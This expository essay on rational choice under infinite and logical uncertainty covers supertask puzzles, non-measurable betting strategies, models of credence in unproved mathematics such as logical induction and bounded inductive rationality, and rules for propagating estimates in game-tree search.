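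If Eve decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. She will do well if she can irrevocably commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. A resolution is not enough, because after a million pieces she would still gain by taking one more. If she cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice will not influence her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take each piece, and so to lose the Garden. They think she loses it because she cannot bind herself, and that none of her choices is irrational.

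This verdict depends on their claim that norms of rationality apply to individual decisions and never only to a whole series. They argue that people always face particular decisions at particular times, so a norm for the series alone could not motivate anyone. An opponent could reply that Eve foresees that the whole series ends badly. But if she cannot bind herself, she never has a chance to act on this knowledge.

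Bacon's second puzzle is harder for them. They can say that each of Eve's choices was rational, but the player in Bacon's puzzle must give infinitely many wrong answers however she plays. If she answers yes infinitely often, each yes follows an earlier yes and earns nothing. If she answers yes only finitely often, infinitely many unrewarded noes come before the first yes. If she never answers yes, all her answers go unrewarded.

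Being able to commit in advance would still help her. Suppose the rewards are £1/2 at 1:00, £1/4 at 12:30, £1/8 at 12:20 and so on, for a total of £1. Before noon, she could commit to answering "yes" in every round before 12:06 and "no" in the last ten rounds. She would earn the rewards for all ten of those rounds and miss only about a tenth of a penny. If she committed to switching to "no" earlier, she would lose even less, so she has no best plan, just as Eve has no best selection.

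### Whether any expected value is left

The payoffs in Eve's case are definite, but strategies that use representatives may have an undefined probability of success. A lecture note on MIT OpenCourseWare presents Bacon's related problem about an infinite line of prisoners. Each wears a red or blue hat, chosen by coin toss, and must guess its colour after seeing only the hats in front. If they agree on representatives beforehand, as Alice did, only finitely many of them will guess wrong. But a prisoner cannot learn anything about her own hat from the ones she sees, so she seems to have only an even chance of guessing right.

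These two claims cannot both hold in ordinary probability theory. If every prisoner had a probability of 1/2 of guessing wrong, the probability that infinitely many of them guessed wrong would be at least 1/2.

Hart (2013), in *Choice Games*, presents a game that turns this into a conflict over money. Player 1 puts a real number in each of infinitely many boxes. Player 2 may open all the boxes except one, and she wins if she guesses the number in the closed box. She can win with a probability of at least 99%:

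1. She divides the boxes into 100 rows, each infinitely long. Two possible rows belong to the same class if they differ in only finitely many places, and she picks a representative for each class in advance.
2. Every row agrees with its representative from some position onwards. Call the first such position the row's settling point.
3. She chooses one row at random and opens all the boxes in the other 99. She notes the latest of their settling points, R.
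4. In her chosen row, she opens every box except the one at position R. This is enough to show her which class the row belongs to.
5. She guesses that the closed box contains the number that the representative has at position R.

Player 2 is wrong only if her row settles later than all the others. At most one of the 100 rows can do so, so she has at least a 99% chance of being right. With a thousand rows, her chance would be at least 99.9%. If there were only finitely many boxes, Player 1 could fill them with random numbers between 0 and 1 and win with probability 1.

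Now suppose that Player 1 fills the infinitely many boxes in the same random way, and that Player 2 receives £100 if she wins. Whichever row she chooses, the open boxes determine both which box stays closed and what she guesses. The number in the closed box is independent of the numbers in the open boxes, so it matches her guess with probability 0. By this calculation, playing as Player 2 is worth nothing. But for each way of filling the boxes, her random choice of row gives her at least a 99% chance of winning, so by this second calculation, playing is worth at least £99.

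Averaging over the boxes first or the rows first gives the same answer for a measurable event, but the event that Player 2 wins is non-measurable, so she has no single expected value. The guarantee for each filling still holds and may persuade someone who reasons from worst cases, but someone who begins with the random numbers will find the other calculation just as convincing.

Some results of this kind do not need the axiom of choice. In another version, which Hart credits to Phil Reny, Player 1 must write out the decimal expansion of a fraction between 0 and 1, and Player 2 must guess one digit after seeing all the others. A blind guess succeeds one time in ten, but she can again make her chance of success as close to 1 as she likes. All the expansions can be arranged in a list, so she can use the earliest member of each class as its representative. Here Player 1 has no guarantee that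 conflicts with Player 2's 99% guarantee. He cannot choose the digits independently at random, because the result would almost certainly not be a fraction.

Non-measurable payoffs cause trouble even for strict dominance, a principle that does not involve probability. Under this principle, if one wager pays more than another whatever happens, it is rational to prefer the first. In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss describes a conflict between this principle and the fairness of a spinner.

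Let x be an irrational number. Two points on the dial are in the same class if some whole number of turns of x degrees leads from one to the other. We pick a representative for each class and label every point with the number n of turns that lead to it from the representative, using negative numbers for turns the other way. A wager pays n/(1 + |n|), which is between −1 and 1 and increases with n. An extra turn of x degrees after each spin raises the label by 1 wherever the spinner stops, so the wager always pays more. But if the spinner is fair, the extra turn should make no difference, because it only changes where the dial's zero is.

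If the original wager had an expected value, adding the turn would leave that value unchanged, because the spinner is fair. But the turn also raises the payoff in every case, so the expected value would have to rise. The wager therefore has no expected value. Pruss suggests restricting dominance to wagers that someone could implement, and he thinks it plausible that no one could implement a non-measurable wager. For measurable wagers, expected value satisfies both dominance and symmetry. Anyone who wants dominance to cover all wagers must give up symmetry or the axiom of choice.

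### Whether the agent's limits remove the problem

Pruss's restriction suggests a more general reply to these cases, which is that no finite agent could hold such strategies, so decision theory can ignore them. This reply is strong against Alice's strategy in Bacon's game. She needs a representative for every class, and there is no rule for picking them, so she could not write the strategy down or program a machine to follow it. Mormann imagines an ideal mathematician who chooses from the first set in one second, from the second in half a second, and so on. This method would work for a list of sets, but no list can contain all of Alice's classes.

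The reply is weaker against the other cases, because Bob's strategy, the lion's strategy and the rule for earning rewards in Bacon's second puzzle can each be stated in one sentence. But a finite agent could not complete infinitely many actions in an hour, or follow the lion's every movement without delay. Pruss doubts that supertasks are possible, and if he is right, nobody could ever face the situations in Bacon's puzzles.

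However, some infinite games can be won with a finite strategy. Finkel cites a theorem by Büchi and Landweber that if a finite-state machine can recognise a game's winning set by reading the word one letter at a time, an algorithm can work out who wins and produce a winning strategy that another finite-state machine can follow. Finkel also proves that, for winning sets recognised by a slightly more flexible kind of machine, there is a game in which Player 2 has a winning strategy that no computer program can carry out.

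It is also hard to appeal to the agent's limits while defending the standard model as an ideal that real agents should approach, because an ideal agent has no such limits. In the game with blocks of 0s and 1s, an omniscient Player 1 would know that neither player has a winning strategy and that tossing coins gives her no defined probability of winning. She would still have to write down an opening block, and a finite player trying to imitate her would have no correct choice to copy.

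## Formal models of belief in unproved mathematics

A player who cannot find a perfect strategy still has to decide how confident to be in the available plans. Standard decision theory offers little help because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the player already knows every logical consequence of what they know. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, described this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Others have since tried to revise the theory so that a reasonable person can be unsure about mathematics.

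### Savage's difficulty

Savage imagined someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with Savage's theory, they would have to compute the digit first, even if doing so cost more than they could win.

Two laws of probability are enough to derive the problem. One gives every logical truth a credence of 1. The other lets us add the credences of statements that cannot both be true. Write Cr(A) for the credence in A, and suppose that A entails B. Then B can be true in two ways that exclude each other, with A or without it:

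Cr(B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B and not A)

If A entails B, then Cr(B), the credence in B, cannot be lower than Cr(A). Let R be a statement of the rules of chess and let W be "White can force a win". A player who knows the rules has Cr(R) = 1. The rules settle the value of the opening position, so R entails either W or its negation. Cr(W) must therefore be 1 if R entails W, and 0 if R entails the negation. A player with a credence of 0.2 in W is incoherent, meaning her credences break the laws of probability, although nobody can tell her whether to raise that credence to 1 or lower it to 0. The same is true of claims about the digits of π, which are settled by its definition.

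Admitting a little doubt about the rules does not help much. Doubt about a conclusion cannot exceed the total doubt about its premises, so someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises must have a credence of at least 0.98 in anything the premises jointly entail.

The usual defence of the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is sure to lose. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if White can force a win at chess. A player with a credence of 0.2 that White can do so would pay up to £20 for the ticket, and if White cannot, she is sure to lose her money. But a bookmaker who wanted to exploit her would first have to solve chess to know that the ticket was worthless.

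Thinking also has no value for a logically omniscient agent. In an exercise in *Bounded Rationality*, an agent can turn left, turn right, or first compute which turn is better. If computing takes any effort, one of the turns generally has higher expected utility than computing, because the agent's credences already reflect everything the computation could reveal. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case in which Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Moriarty has left the answer on a note that Watson could read with a tiny effort. By the standard theory, Watson should not bother to look, because he is already certain of the answer.

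### Respecting only the inferences one has made

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year. He pointed out that the difficulty affects everything that follows from what a person knows, not just statements about π. He proposed replacing logical possibility with possibility as far as the person knows. A chess player can know the rules and how to reason from one position back to the position before it, without having put all this knowledge together. Her credences must respect the inferences she knows, and only those. She gives a credence of 1 to what she knows and adds the credences of two statements when she knows that they exclude each other.

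On this account, she may pay £20 for the ticket on White. If she would pay that much, she should pay at most £80 for a ticket on Black, because she knows that White and Black cannot both force a win. A bookmaker who had secretly solved chess could still win money from her, but only because he knew more than she did.

Hacking's standard seems to favour people who don't think, since someone who has made no inferences has none that their beliefs must respect. Elga and Rayo object that theories this permissive allow someone to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which they say would be irrational. A defender of Hacking can answer that anyone who understands the word "and" already knows that "sunny and windy" implies "sunny". This defence works for single steps, but someone who knows every step of a long proof may still doubt its conclusion.

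Another statistician, I. J. Good, described an "evolving" probability, which can change over time through thought alone. His agent need not give two equivalent statements the same probability until she has seen that they are equivalent. A player might value the chess ticket at £20 in the morning, spend the day finding better defences for Black, and value it at £15 in the evening. Both values can be reasonable, because each reflects the analysis she had done by then.

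It is difficult to say how the change from £20 to £15 should happen. In the standard theory, a person who learns E replaces her credence in A with her old credence in A given E. This rule cannot produce the change if E is a mathematical fact, because E had a credence of 1 or 0 from the start. Elga and Rayo consider new constraints on how credences change a promising alternative to their own view, but they note that finding the right constraints takes a good deal of theoretical work. One plausible constraint is that the player should not expect her credence to move in a particular direction. If she is confident that an evening's analysis will lower it to 0.15, she has a reason to lower it now.

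### Fewer sentences, or more states

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 to keep the laws of probability but apply them only to the sentences that an agent with limited resources considers. Her credences must avoid any incoherence that deductions within that set of sentences can reveal.

Suppose a player's set of sentences contains "White can force a win", "Black can force a win", "both can force a draw" and their simple combinations. She knows from Zermelo's theorem that exactly one of the three is true, so she could value £100 tickets on them at £20, £1 and £79. If she valued them at £20, £1 and £89, a bookmaker who knew nothing about chess beyond the theorem could sell her all three for £110 and pay out only £100. If the set also included the value of every chess position and the rules that link each position to the next, it would contain all of backward induction, and her credence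 in a win for White would again have to be 0 or 1.

So the answer depends on which sentences we put in the set, and two equally good reasoners could disagree only because they chose different sets. Gaifman can reply that, given the theory's purpose, the set should reflect what the agent can handle. For example, most chess players can handle the three possible values of the game, but none can handle every position.

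The economist Barton Lipman took another approach in 1999. Decision theorists usually represent uncertainty with a set of states, each a complete way that things might be. Lipman's set may include impossible states. For example, even if the usual rules of chess entail a draw, it may include a state in which those rules hold and White can force a win. He derives the states from the agent's preferences. If these satisfy his axioms, the agent chooses as if she were maximising expected utility over the states. If a ticket pays £100 when White can force a win, a player who gives a total credence of 0.2 to the states in which White can do so values it at 0.2 × £100 = £20.

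Impossible states make it easy to represent doubt, but they also let the description of a bet affect its value. Suppose one ticket pays if White can force a win, and another pays if Black has no strategy that secures at least a draw. The two conditions are logically equivalent, but a player who gives some credence to impossible states in which only one of the tickets pays might value the first at £20 and the second at £30. A bookmaker could then buy the first from her for £21 and sell her the second for £29, making £8 whether or not White can force a win. Elga and Rayo raise a related problem for incoherent credences in general. A pianist using her left hand can describe the same action as using the second finger from the left or the fourth from the right. If the two descriptions can have different expected values, the theory needs a further rule about which one to use.

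No set of states can preserve every obvious inference without also preserving inferences that are not obvious. This is a problem for the proposal to admit impossible states only when their impossibility is hard to detect. The proposal would rule out a state in which it is sunny and windy but not sunny, but could allow one that gives chess the wrong value.

### Why one set of credences is not enough

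Elga and Rayo's argument for this is short, and the game of 21 illustrates it. To anyone who knows the rules, "leaving 18 wins" obviously entails "leaving 15 wins", which obviously entails "leaving 12 wins", and so on down to 3. If a player's credences respect each of these steps, then

Cr(18) ≤ Cr(15) ≤ Cr(12) ≤ Cr(9) ≤ Cr(6) ≤ Cr(3)

where Cr(18) is her credence that leaving 18 wins. She can see at once that leaving 18 wins, so Cr(18) = 1. Every other credence in the chain must then also be 1, and she has to be certain of the whole winning strategy. Yet most newcomers are sure about 18 and have no idea about 3.

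The same happens with any proof that reaches a surprising conclusion by easy steps. We could allow credence to drop a little at each step, so that five drops of 0.1 would take the player's credence from 1 to 0.5. But if a drop of 0.1 is acceptable for every obvious inference, someone could be 0.1 more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

Elga and Rayo conclude that a person needs several sets of credences, each for a different condition in which she might have to choose. Their everyday example is a crossword clue with four blanks followed by M and T. Someone may know perfectly well how to spell "dreamt" and be able to use it in an essay, but still fail to fill in the blanks. She has the information for one purpose and not for another. An *access table* lists the conditions and gives a coherent set of credences for each. Part of the table for a newcomer to the game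 of 21 might look like this:

| What the player has in mind | Credence that leaving 18 wins | Credence that leaving 6 wins |
|---|---|---|
| the choice between leaving 5 and leaving 6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| the last two moves of the game | 1 | 0.5 |
| all the steps from 18 back to 6 | 1 | 1 |

The player should maximise expected utility using the row for her present condition. To count as logically competent, she needs access only to the obvious connections between the sentences she is attending to, so the first row can contain 0.5 without making her incompetent. The chain of inequalities no longer applies, because only the row in which she has every step in mind has to respect them all.

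Thinking then consists of moving from one condition to another and keeping what each one makes obvious. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((sunny and not windy) or sunny) and not (windy and sunny) and ((sunny and windy) or windy)

If Watson decides quickly and his credence in the sentence is above 0.05, the bet looks worth taking. But he attends to the sentence's parts in turn. The first part is true exactly when it is sunny, and the last exactly when it is windy. The middle part rules out both at once, so the sentence cannot be true and Watson declines. Elga and Rayo treat each step as a choice like any other, so it is rational for Watson to attend to a new part if he expects this to help him more than rereading an old part or enjoying a childhood memory.

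On this view, a player might value the chess ticket at £20 when asked about White's chances and at £30 when asked whether Black can always hold a draw. Each valuation can be rational in its own conditions, but a bookmaker could make money from her by steering her attention from one question to the other. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their credences more unified, but only when the thinking is worth the effort, which it may not be for a player with £8 at stake.

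Two further objections are harder to answer. First, people may not make even the connections that the model requires within one condition. A card player who knows the chances of an ace (4/52), a heart (13/52) and the ace of hearts (1/52) should have a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", but many people would not. Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, accept that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be messy. Second, deciding whether to think takes thought, and deciding whether to think about that takes more, which starts a regress. Elga and Rayo reply in part that the access table is an outside theorist's description, so Watson does not need to calculate with it. They also grant that at some point a person has to pick an option without weighing the downsides of picking it that way.

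### Logical induction

All of these repairs are attempts to specify which credences are acceptable at a given time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, published logical induction, a theory for judging a reasoner by its whole history instead. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat credences as prices in a market that runs forever.

Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The market works as follows:

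1. Every day, a slow but reliable program adds newly proved theorems to a public list.
2. The market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. This price is the reasoner's credence on that day.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
4. We value a trader's cash and shares in every way that the theorems on the list do not yet rule out by simple logic. This gives a range from the worst case to the best.

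A trader exploits the market if the bottom of this range never falls below some fixed amount while the top grows without limit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind exploits it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes this condition as a ban on unbounded profit at bounded risk.

In races like the game of 21, if players may add 1 or 2, the second player can force a win whenever the target is a multiple of 3. Suppose that the market keeps returning to a price of 0.6 for sentences of the form "the second player can force a win in the race to 3n", for ever larger n. A trader who has noticed the pattern buys one share for 0.6 and waits until the list contains a proof of that sentence. The share is then worth 1, so the trader has gained 0.4 and can buy another. Because the trader never holds more than one unproved share, it never risks more than 0.6 of its own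 money, but its profits have no limit. A logical inductor's prices therefore cannot keep returning to 0.6. The same argument rules out any other fixed price below 1, so the prices of these sentences must approach 1.

The proof of any particular race may take far longer than a day to appear on the list, but the trader needs only the pattern, which is quick to write down. *Logical Induction* describes this as learning to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before there are resources to check the individual statements. If no efficient program can find a pattern, prices come to match overall frequencies. For example, if the distant decimal digits of π look random to every such program, the price of "this digit is a 7" will settle near 0.1.

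It is not obvious that any market can satisfy the condition, because there are infinitely many traders and some of them respond to the prices themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by adding more traders each day, giving each a limited budget, and combining all their orders into those of one large trader. They then look for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Because the orders must vary continuously with the prices, the Brouwer fixed-point theorem, which is equivalent to the fact that Hex cannot end in a draw, guarantees that such prices exist. The procedure is computable but much too slow for practical use.

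A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the limit, where its prices obey all the laws of probability. On any given day, it may give different prices to equivalent sentences that nobody has yet shown to be equivalent, as Hacking and Good would allow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* adds that logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning process, which is close to the constraint that Good's evolving probabilities lacked.

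The price of the chess ticket would eventually become 0 or 1, because chess is finite and the list would one day contain the game's value. Until then, it would reflect whatever patterns traders had found across other games and smaller problems.

Levine suggests using such prices in games between programs that can read each other's source code. He describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, by a surprising theorem of mathematical logic. But FairBot treats an opponent it has proved nothing about the same way as one that will certainly not cooperate. A program with prices on sentences could have a credence of 0.8 that its opponent will cooperate, and revise it as it finds more proofs.

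### Bounded inductive rationality

To make a decision, an agent needs credences and also estimates of how good the outcome of each option would be. Estimates about options that the agent never takes are hard to correct. If a logical inductor is almost sure that it will not take an option, bets on what would happen if it did are rarely settled, so a mistaken estimate can survive. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that trying options at random would solve this problem, but they do not think that rationality should require an agent to act at random, so they put conditions directly on the agent's choices.

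Another reason for formal models to avoid assuming omniscience applies even to agents with unlimited computing power. Suppose that one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it knows that it will take the certain option, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows that it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the certain 1/2. No agent can therefore be omniscient and also choose the best option here. Games between good players have a similar structure, since each player's best choice depends on what the other predicts.

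The theory describes an agent facing an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its payoff, and then receives a payoff between 0 and 1. It also has access to a collection of *hypotheses*, which are rules that specify an option in each round and the payoff to expect from it. The collection might contain every rule that a computer can apply within a certain time. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

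The condition of *no overestimation* is that, on average and in the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed what it receives:

(1/T) × (sum of estimates − sum of payoffs up to round T) ends up at or below 0

On its own, this allows absurd behaviour. An agent that always estimates 0 satisfies it, whatever it chooses.

The condition of *coverage* concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may reject such a hypothesis a finite number of times without giving any reason. To go on rejecting it forever, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The results must be bad enough that the hypothesis's record,

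sum over tests of (payoff − promise)

falls below every limit in the rounds where the agent rejects it.

To see how the conditions work together, suppose that in each round the agent can take a certain 0.4 or a bet that pays the value of a binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. Each round uses a more remote digit, and the agent cannot compute the digits in time. An overcautious agent always takes the 0.4 and estimates 0.4. Now suppose one hypothesis recommends the bet every time and promises 0.49. Because this is always more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis. If the digits are unpredictable, the tests pay 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if that record falls, so it must eventually raise its estimate to at least 0.49. To avoid overestimating, it must then earn at least 0.49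 on average, which requires taking the bet most of the time. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent earns at least 0.5 on average.

If the certain payment were 0.6 instead, a hypothesis that recommended taking it and predicted a payoff of 0.6 would be right every time, so the agent would learn to take it. Under standard theory, the only advice would be to compute the digit.

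Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the argument holds for any *pseudo-random* lottery, one whose results are fixed but which no sufficiently fast program can beat by choosing in advance which rounds to play. The agent comes to earn at least the lottery's average payoff. That π fits this description is an assumption, since as far as they know, nobody has established whether a program could guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps.

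They also show that if some option has a guaranteed payoff that a fast enough program can identify, the agent will come to earn at least that much on average. In the puzzle where one option depends on the agent's own choice, it therefore learns to take the certain 1/2. Each time it does, the other option would have paid 1, but an agent that switched to that option would receive nothing. Many learning theorists would still count taking the 1/2 as a failure, because they measure an agent's *regret*, how much more it would have earned by following the best available advice.

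Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by auctioning each decision among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the payoff it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the payoff. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, while those that deliver what they promise keep theirs. Each also receives a small allowance, so a hypothesis that starts badly can always bid again. The researchers prove that such an agent cannot, in general, use only as much computing time as its hypotheses, but an agent built this way needs only slightly more.

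When two of these agents play each other repeatedly, each eventually earns at least as much as it could guarantee with a fixed choice. In a game where White can force a win, the agent playing White will therefore eventually win almost every time. In Matching Pennies, no fixed choice guarantees a win, so this result doesn't guarantee either player any wins.

The theory is much less definite about games in which both players can gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each receives 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and a lone cooperator receives 0. Each player can then guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives each agent more than its guarantee, the agents may settle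 into that pattern or one arbitrarily close to it. Steady cooperation is one such pattern. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 will fail its tests if the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, because both then receive only 0.2.

They see this as an advantage, since many other learning agents always end up defecting. It also means the conditions do not determine a game's outcome. One pair of agents could earn 0.6 each and another pair 0.3 each, even though both pairs are boundedly rational in this sense.

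### What the limit leaves open today

The conditions on a logical inductor apply in the limit, so they place almost no restriction on the price someone gives the chess ticket this afternoon. If we change a logical inductor's prices on the first million days however we like, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from a million days of bad prices. It could therefore value the chess ticket at £1 or £99 today without violating the condition. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their own theory has the same feature. Their agent must learn to bet at even odds on the binary digits of π, but need not do so at first. They add that no theory of this kind could determine the odds at which to bet with colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved statement about prime numbers.

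The theorem can be correct about the limit without helping anyone choose a move in the game they are playing. Suppose that White can force a win at chess, and that an agent must repeatedly choose a complete strategy for White. Some hypothesis in the agent's collection recommends a winning strategy every time and promises a win. This answer is fixed, so it counts as fast to compute, however large the strategy is. The promised win always occurs, so the agent will eventually win almost every game.

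The auction can be slow even with a short list of hypotheses. As one possible schedule, Oesterheld and colleagues give the hypothesis in place i on the list an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose that an early hypothesis reliably earns 0.5, and that the tenth could win every time but starts with no wealth. The tenth must save more than 0.5 before it can outbid the early one. Its allowance is 1/100 in the first round, 1/200 in the second, and so on, so this takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Dividing by the square root of n instead of n shortens the wait to about 660 rounds. Over those 660 rounds, however, the agent may overestimate its payoffs by up to about 0.12 a round, compared with less than 0.02 on the original schedule. Both schedules satisfy the theory, which gives no reason to prefer either for a series of 1,000 games.

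A player can get more help by treating the game as one of a series in which some games have already been solved. The centre opening wins on a 10×10 Hex board, which is some evidence that it wins on 11×11. Perfect play leads to a draw in checkers and Othello, which may be some evidence that it does in chess. But the first player wins Connect Four with perfect play, and neither theory determines whether chess is more like checkers or Connect Four. Two careful people could start from different comparisons and end up with credences of 0.05 and 0.3 that White wins with perfect play.

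In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) reaches a similar view using a model of fair bets on unproved statements. He relates it to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of semi-rigorous proofs, which would show that a result is very probably true when proving it with certainty would take too many resources. MacFie argues that these probabilities would be partly subjective.

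The older repairs are more useful for a single afternoon, because they apply to credences held at one time. Under them, the player's prices for White, Black and a draw should total £100, and she should check whether two tickets with different descriptions are the same bet. Within those limits, she must supply the numbers herself before she can calculate which move or bet has the highest expected value. Coherence alone does not determine whether she should later stand by a policy she chose before learning the mathematical facts.

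## How an unknown true value enters an expected-value calculation

A player who has settled on credences about the lines in front of her still has to use them to choose a move. If she might not be able to find a winning strategy even when one exists, it is a mistake to simply choose the move after which one is most likely to exist.

### Two ways to score a move

Suppose White must choose between moves A and B in a game without draws. After A, Black has only one legal reply, and White must then pick one of three continuations. Her credence that each is a forced win is 0.4, and she treats the three as independent. After B there is only one line, and her credence that it is a forced win is 0.55.

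A leaves White without a win only if all three continuations fail, so her credence that a win exists after A is

1 − 0.6³ = 1 − 0.216 = 0.784

This is well above 0.55. But if she cannot tell the three lines apart, she must pick one blindly, so her chance of winning is 0.4 after A and 0.55 after B. If a win pays £100, A is worth £40 to her and B is worth £55, so she should play B.

White has to win the game herself, so she should maximise her own chance of winning. 0.784 would be the right value if play stopped after A and an expert with perfect analysis awarded the result.

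Most players are somewhere between the blind one and the expert, because they can think again after playing A. Let q be the probability that this later thinking identifies a winning line, if there is one. We also need some assumptions:

- A line that is not a forced win loses.
- White makes no mistakes once she is on a winning line.
- Her search is equally likely to succeed whether one, two or three of the lines win.
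- A failed search teaches her nothing about which line to prefer, so she picks one at random.

Her own chance of winning after A is then

q × 0.784 + (1 − q) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.384q

This is greater than 0.55 when q is greater than 0.15/0.384, or about 0.39.

| q | Own chance after A | Own chance after B | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.55 | about equal |
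| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | A |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.55 | A |

White may have only a rough idea of q, but mistakes near the threshold make little difference. If she plays A believing that q is 0.5 when it is 0.3, she gives up less than four percentage points.

Adding more lines has limited benefit. With ten continuations at 0.4 each, a win almost certainly exists after A (0.994), but White still needs a q of about 0.25 to prefer A. The threshold never falls below 0.25 however many lines there are, and searching ten lines is usually harder than searching three.

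### Changing the assumptions

The comparison depends heavily on whether the three lines are independent. Suppose White thinks there is an even chance that they all depend on the same idea and so win or lose together. Her credence that at least one line after A wins drops to 0.592, and she needs a q of 0.78 for A to match B. If she puts the chance of a shared idea above about 0.61, B is better even for a perfect searcher.

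A failed search may also teach her something. Suppose that after playing A, White has time to analyse exactly one of the three lines to the end. If it wins, she plays it, and if it loses, she picks one of the other two. Her chance is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64

So analysing a single line makes A better than B. With time to analyse two lines, her chance rises to 0.784, the same as if she could analyse all three, because if the first two lose, she would play the third whether or not she had checked it.

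### Passing estimates up a tree

Game-playing programs face the same problem at every position they examine. A program looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good each position is where its search stops, and uses these estimates to value the earlier positions. There are two classic rules for doing this.

Minimax is backward induction with estimates in place of true values, so White always picks the highest available estimate and Black the lowest.

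The other is the product rule, usually credited to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires each estimate to be a credence that White has a forced win. If the positions one move later have values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the rule is:

White to move: 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

Black to move: v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

On her own turn, White needs only one winning continuation, but on Black's turn, every reply must be winning for White. In the worked example, minimax gives A a value of 0.4 and the product rule gives it 0.784. Minimax is right if White will learn nothing more before her next choice, and the product rule is right if she will learn everything by then.

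*Product Propagation* (Kaindl, Horacek and Scheucher, 2017) describes the conceptual fault in each rule. Minimax treats the estimates as true values, and the product rule treats them as independent probabilities, which they generally are not. Neighbouring positions share most of their pieces, so an attack that works in one often works in the next.

For a choice between two moves, a quantity studied by Chi and Nau, in *Comparison of the Minimax and Product Back-Up Rules*, measures the distance between a win existing and the player getting it. Their *rate of heuristic flaw* is the probability that the better-looking of two positions is a forced loss while the other is a forced win. A win exists if the better-looking move wins, or if it loses and the other wins, so

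credence that a win exists = credence that the better-looking move wins + rate of heuristic flaw

If White always plays the better-looking move and makes no mistakes afterwards, her chance of winning is the existence credence minus the flaw rate.

When the rate is zero, minimax leads to perfect play, but the product rule can still go wrong. Suppose every position with an estimate above 0.5 really is a win for White. After move C, Black can choose between two positions, both estimated at 0.55. After move D, Black can choose between a position estimated at 0.4 and one estimated at 0.9. Minimax gives C a value of 0.55 and D a value of 0.4, so White plays C and wins. The product rule gives C about 0.30 and D 0.36, so White plays D, and Black can beat her by choosing the position estimated at 0.4.

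Baum (1992), in *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players*, argued that the right rule lies between the two and depends on how deep in the tree a position is. When the game reaches a position, the player can search beyond the edge of the original search. If a program looks six moves ahead, then after one move its next search will reach only one move past the old edge, so it will know little more than before. After five moves, it will see five moves past the old edge. In terms of the worked example, q is low near the top of the tree and high near the bottom. Baum found that minimax is roughly correct near the top, and that something closer to the product rule is better near the bottom.

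*A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* (Baum and Smith, 1997) replaced the single estimate at each edge position with a probability distribution, which can represent how much a credence is likely to move with further thought. Suppose each of White's three lines after A has a credence of 0.4 now, and further thought will independently move each to 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. At least one will reach 0.8 with probability 7/8, so A is worth 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7. If further thought would leave all three at 0.4, A would be worth only 0.4.

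### Why the best-looking move tends to disappoint

Taking the highest estimate creates another problem when the estimates contain errors. Suppose White has three moves, each of which gives her a real chance of 0.5, and that each estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate will be 0.6 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. On average it will be

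7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.575

Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is too high by 0.075 on average, because White has probably overrated the move with the highest estimate. Kaindl and colleagues report Pearl's similar complaint that minimax commits a deadly sin of statistics by computing a function of the estimates instead of estimating the function.

The bias follows from a general inequality. For any uncertain quantities X₁, …, Xₙ, where E stands for the expected value,

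E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max E[Xᵢ]

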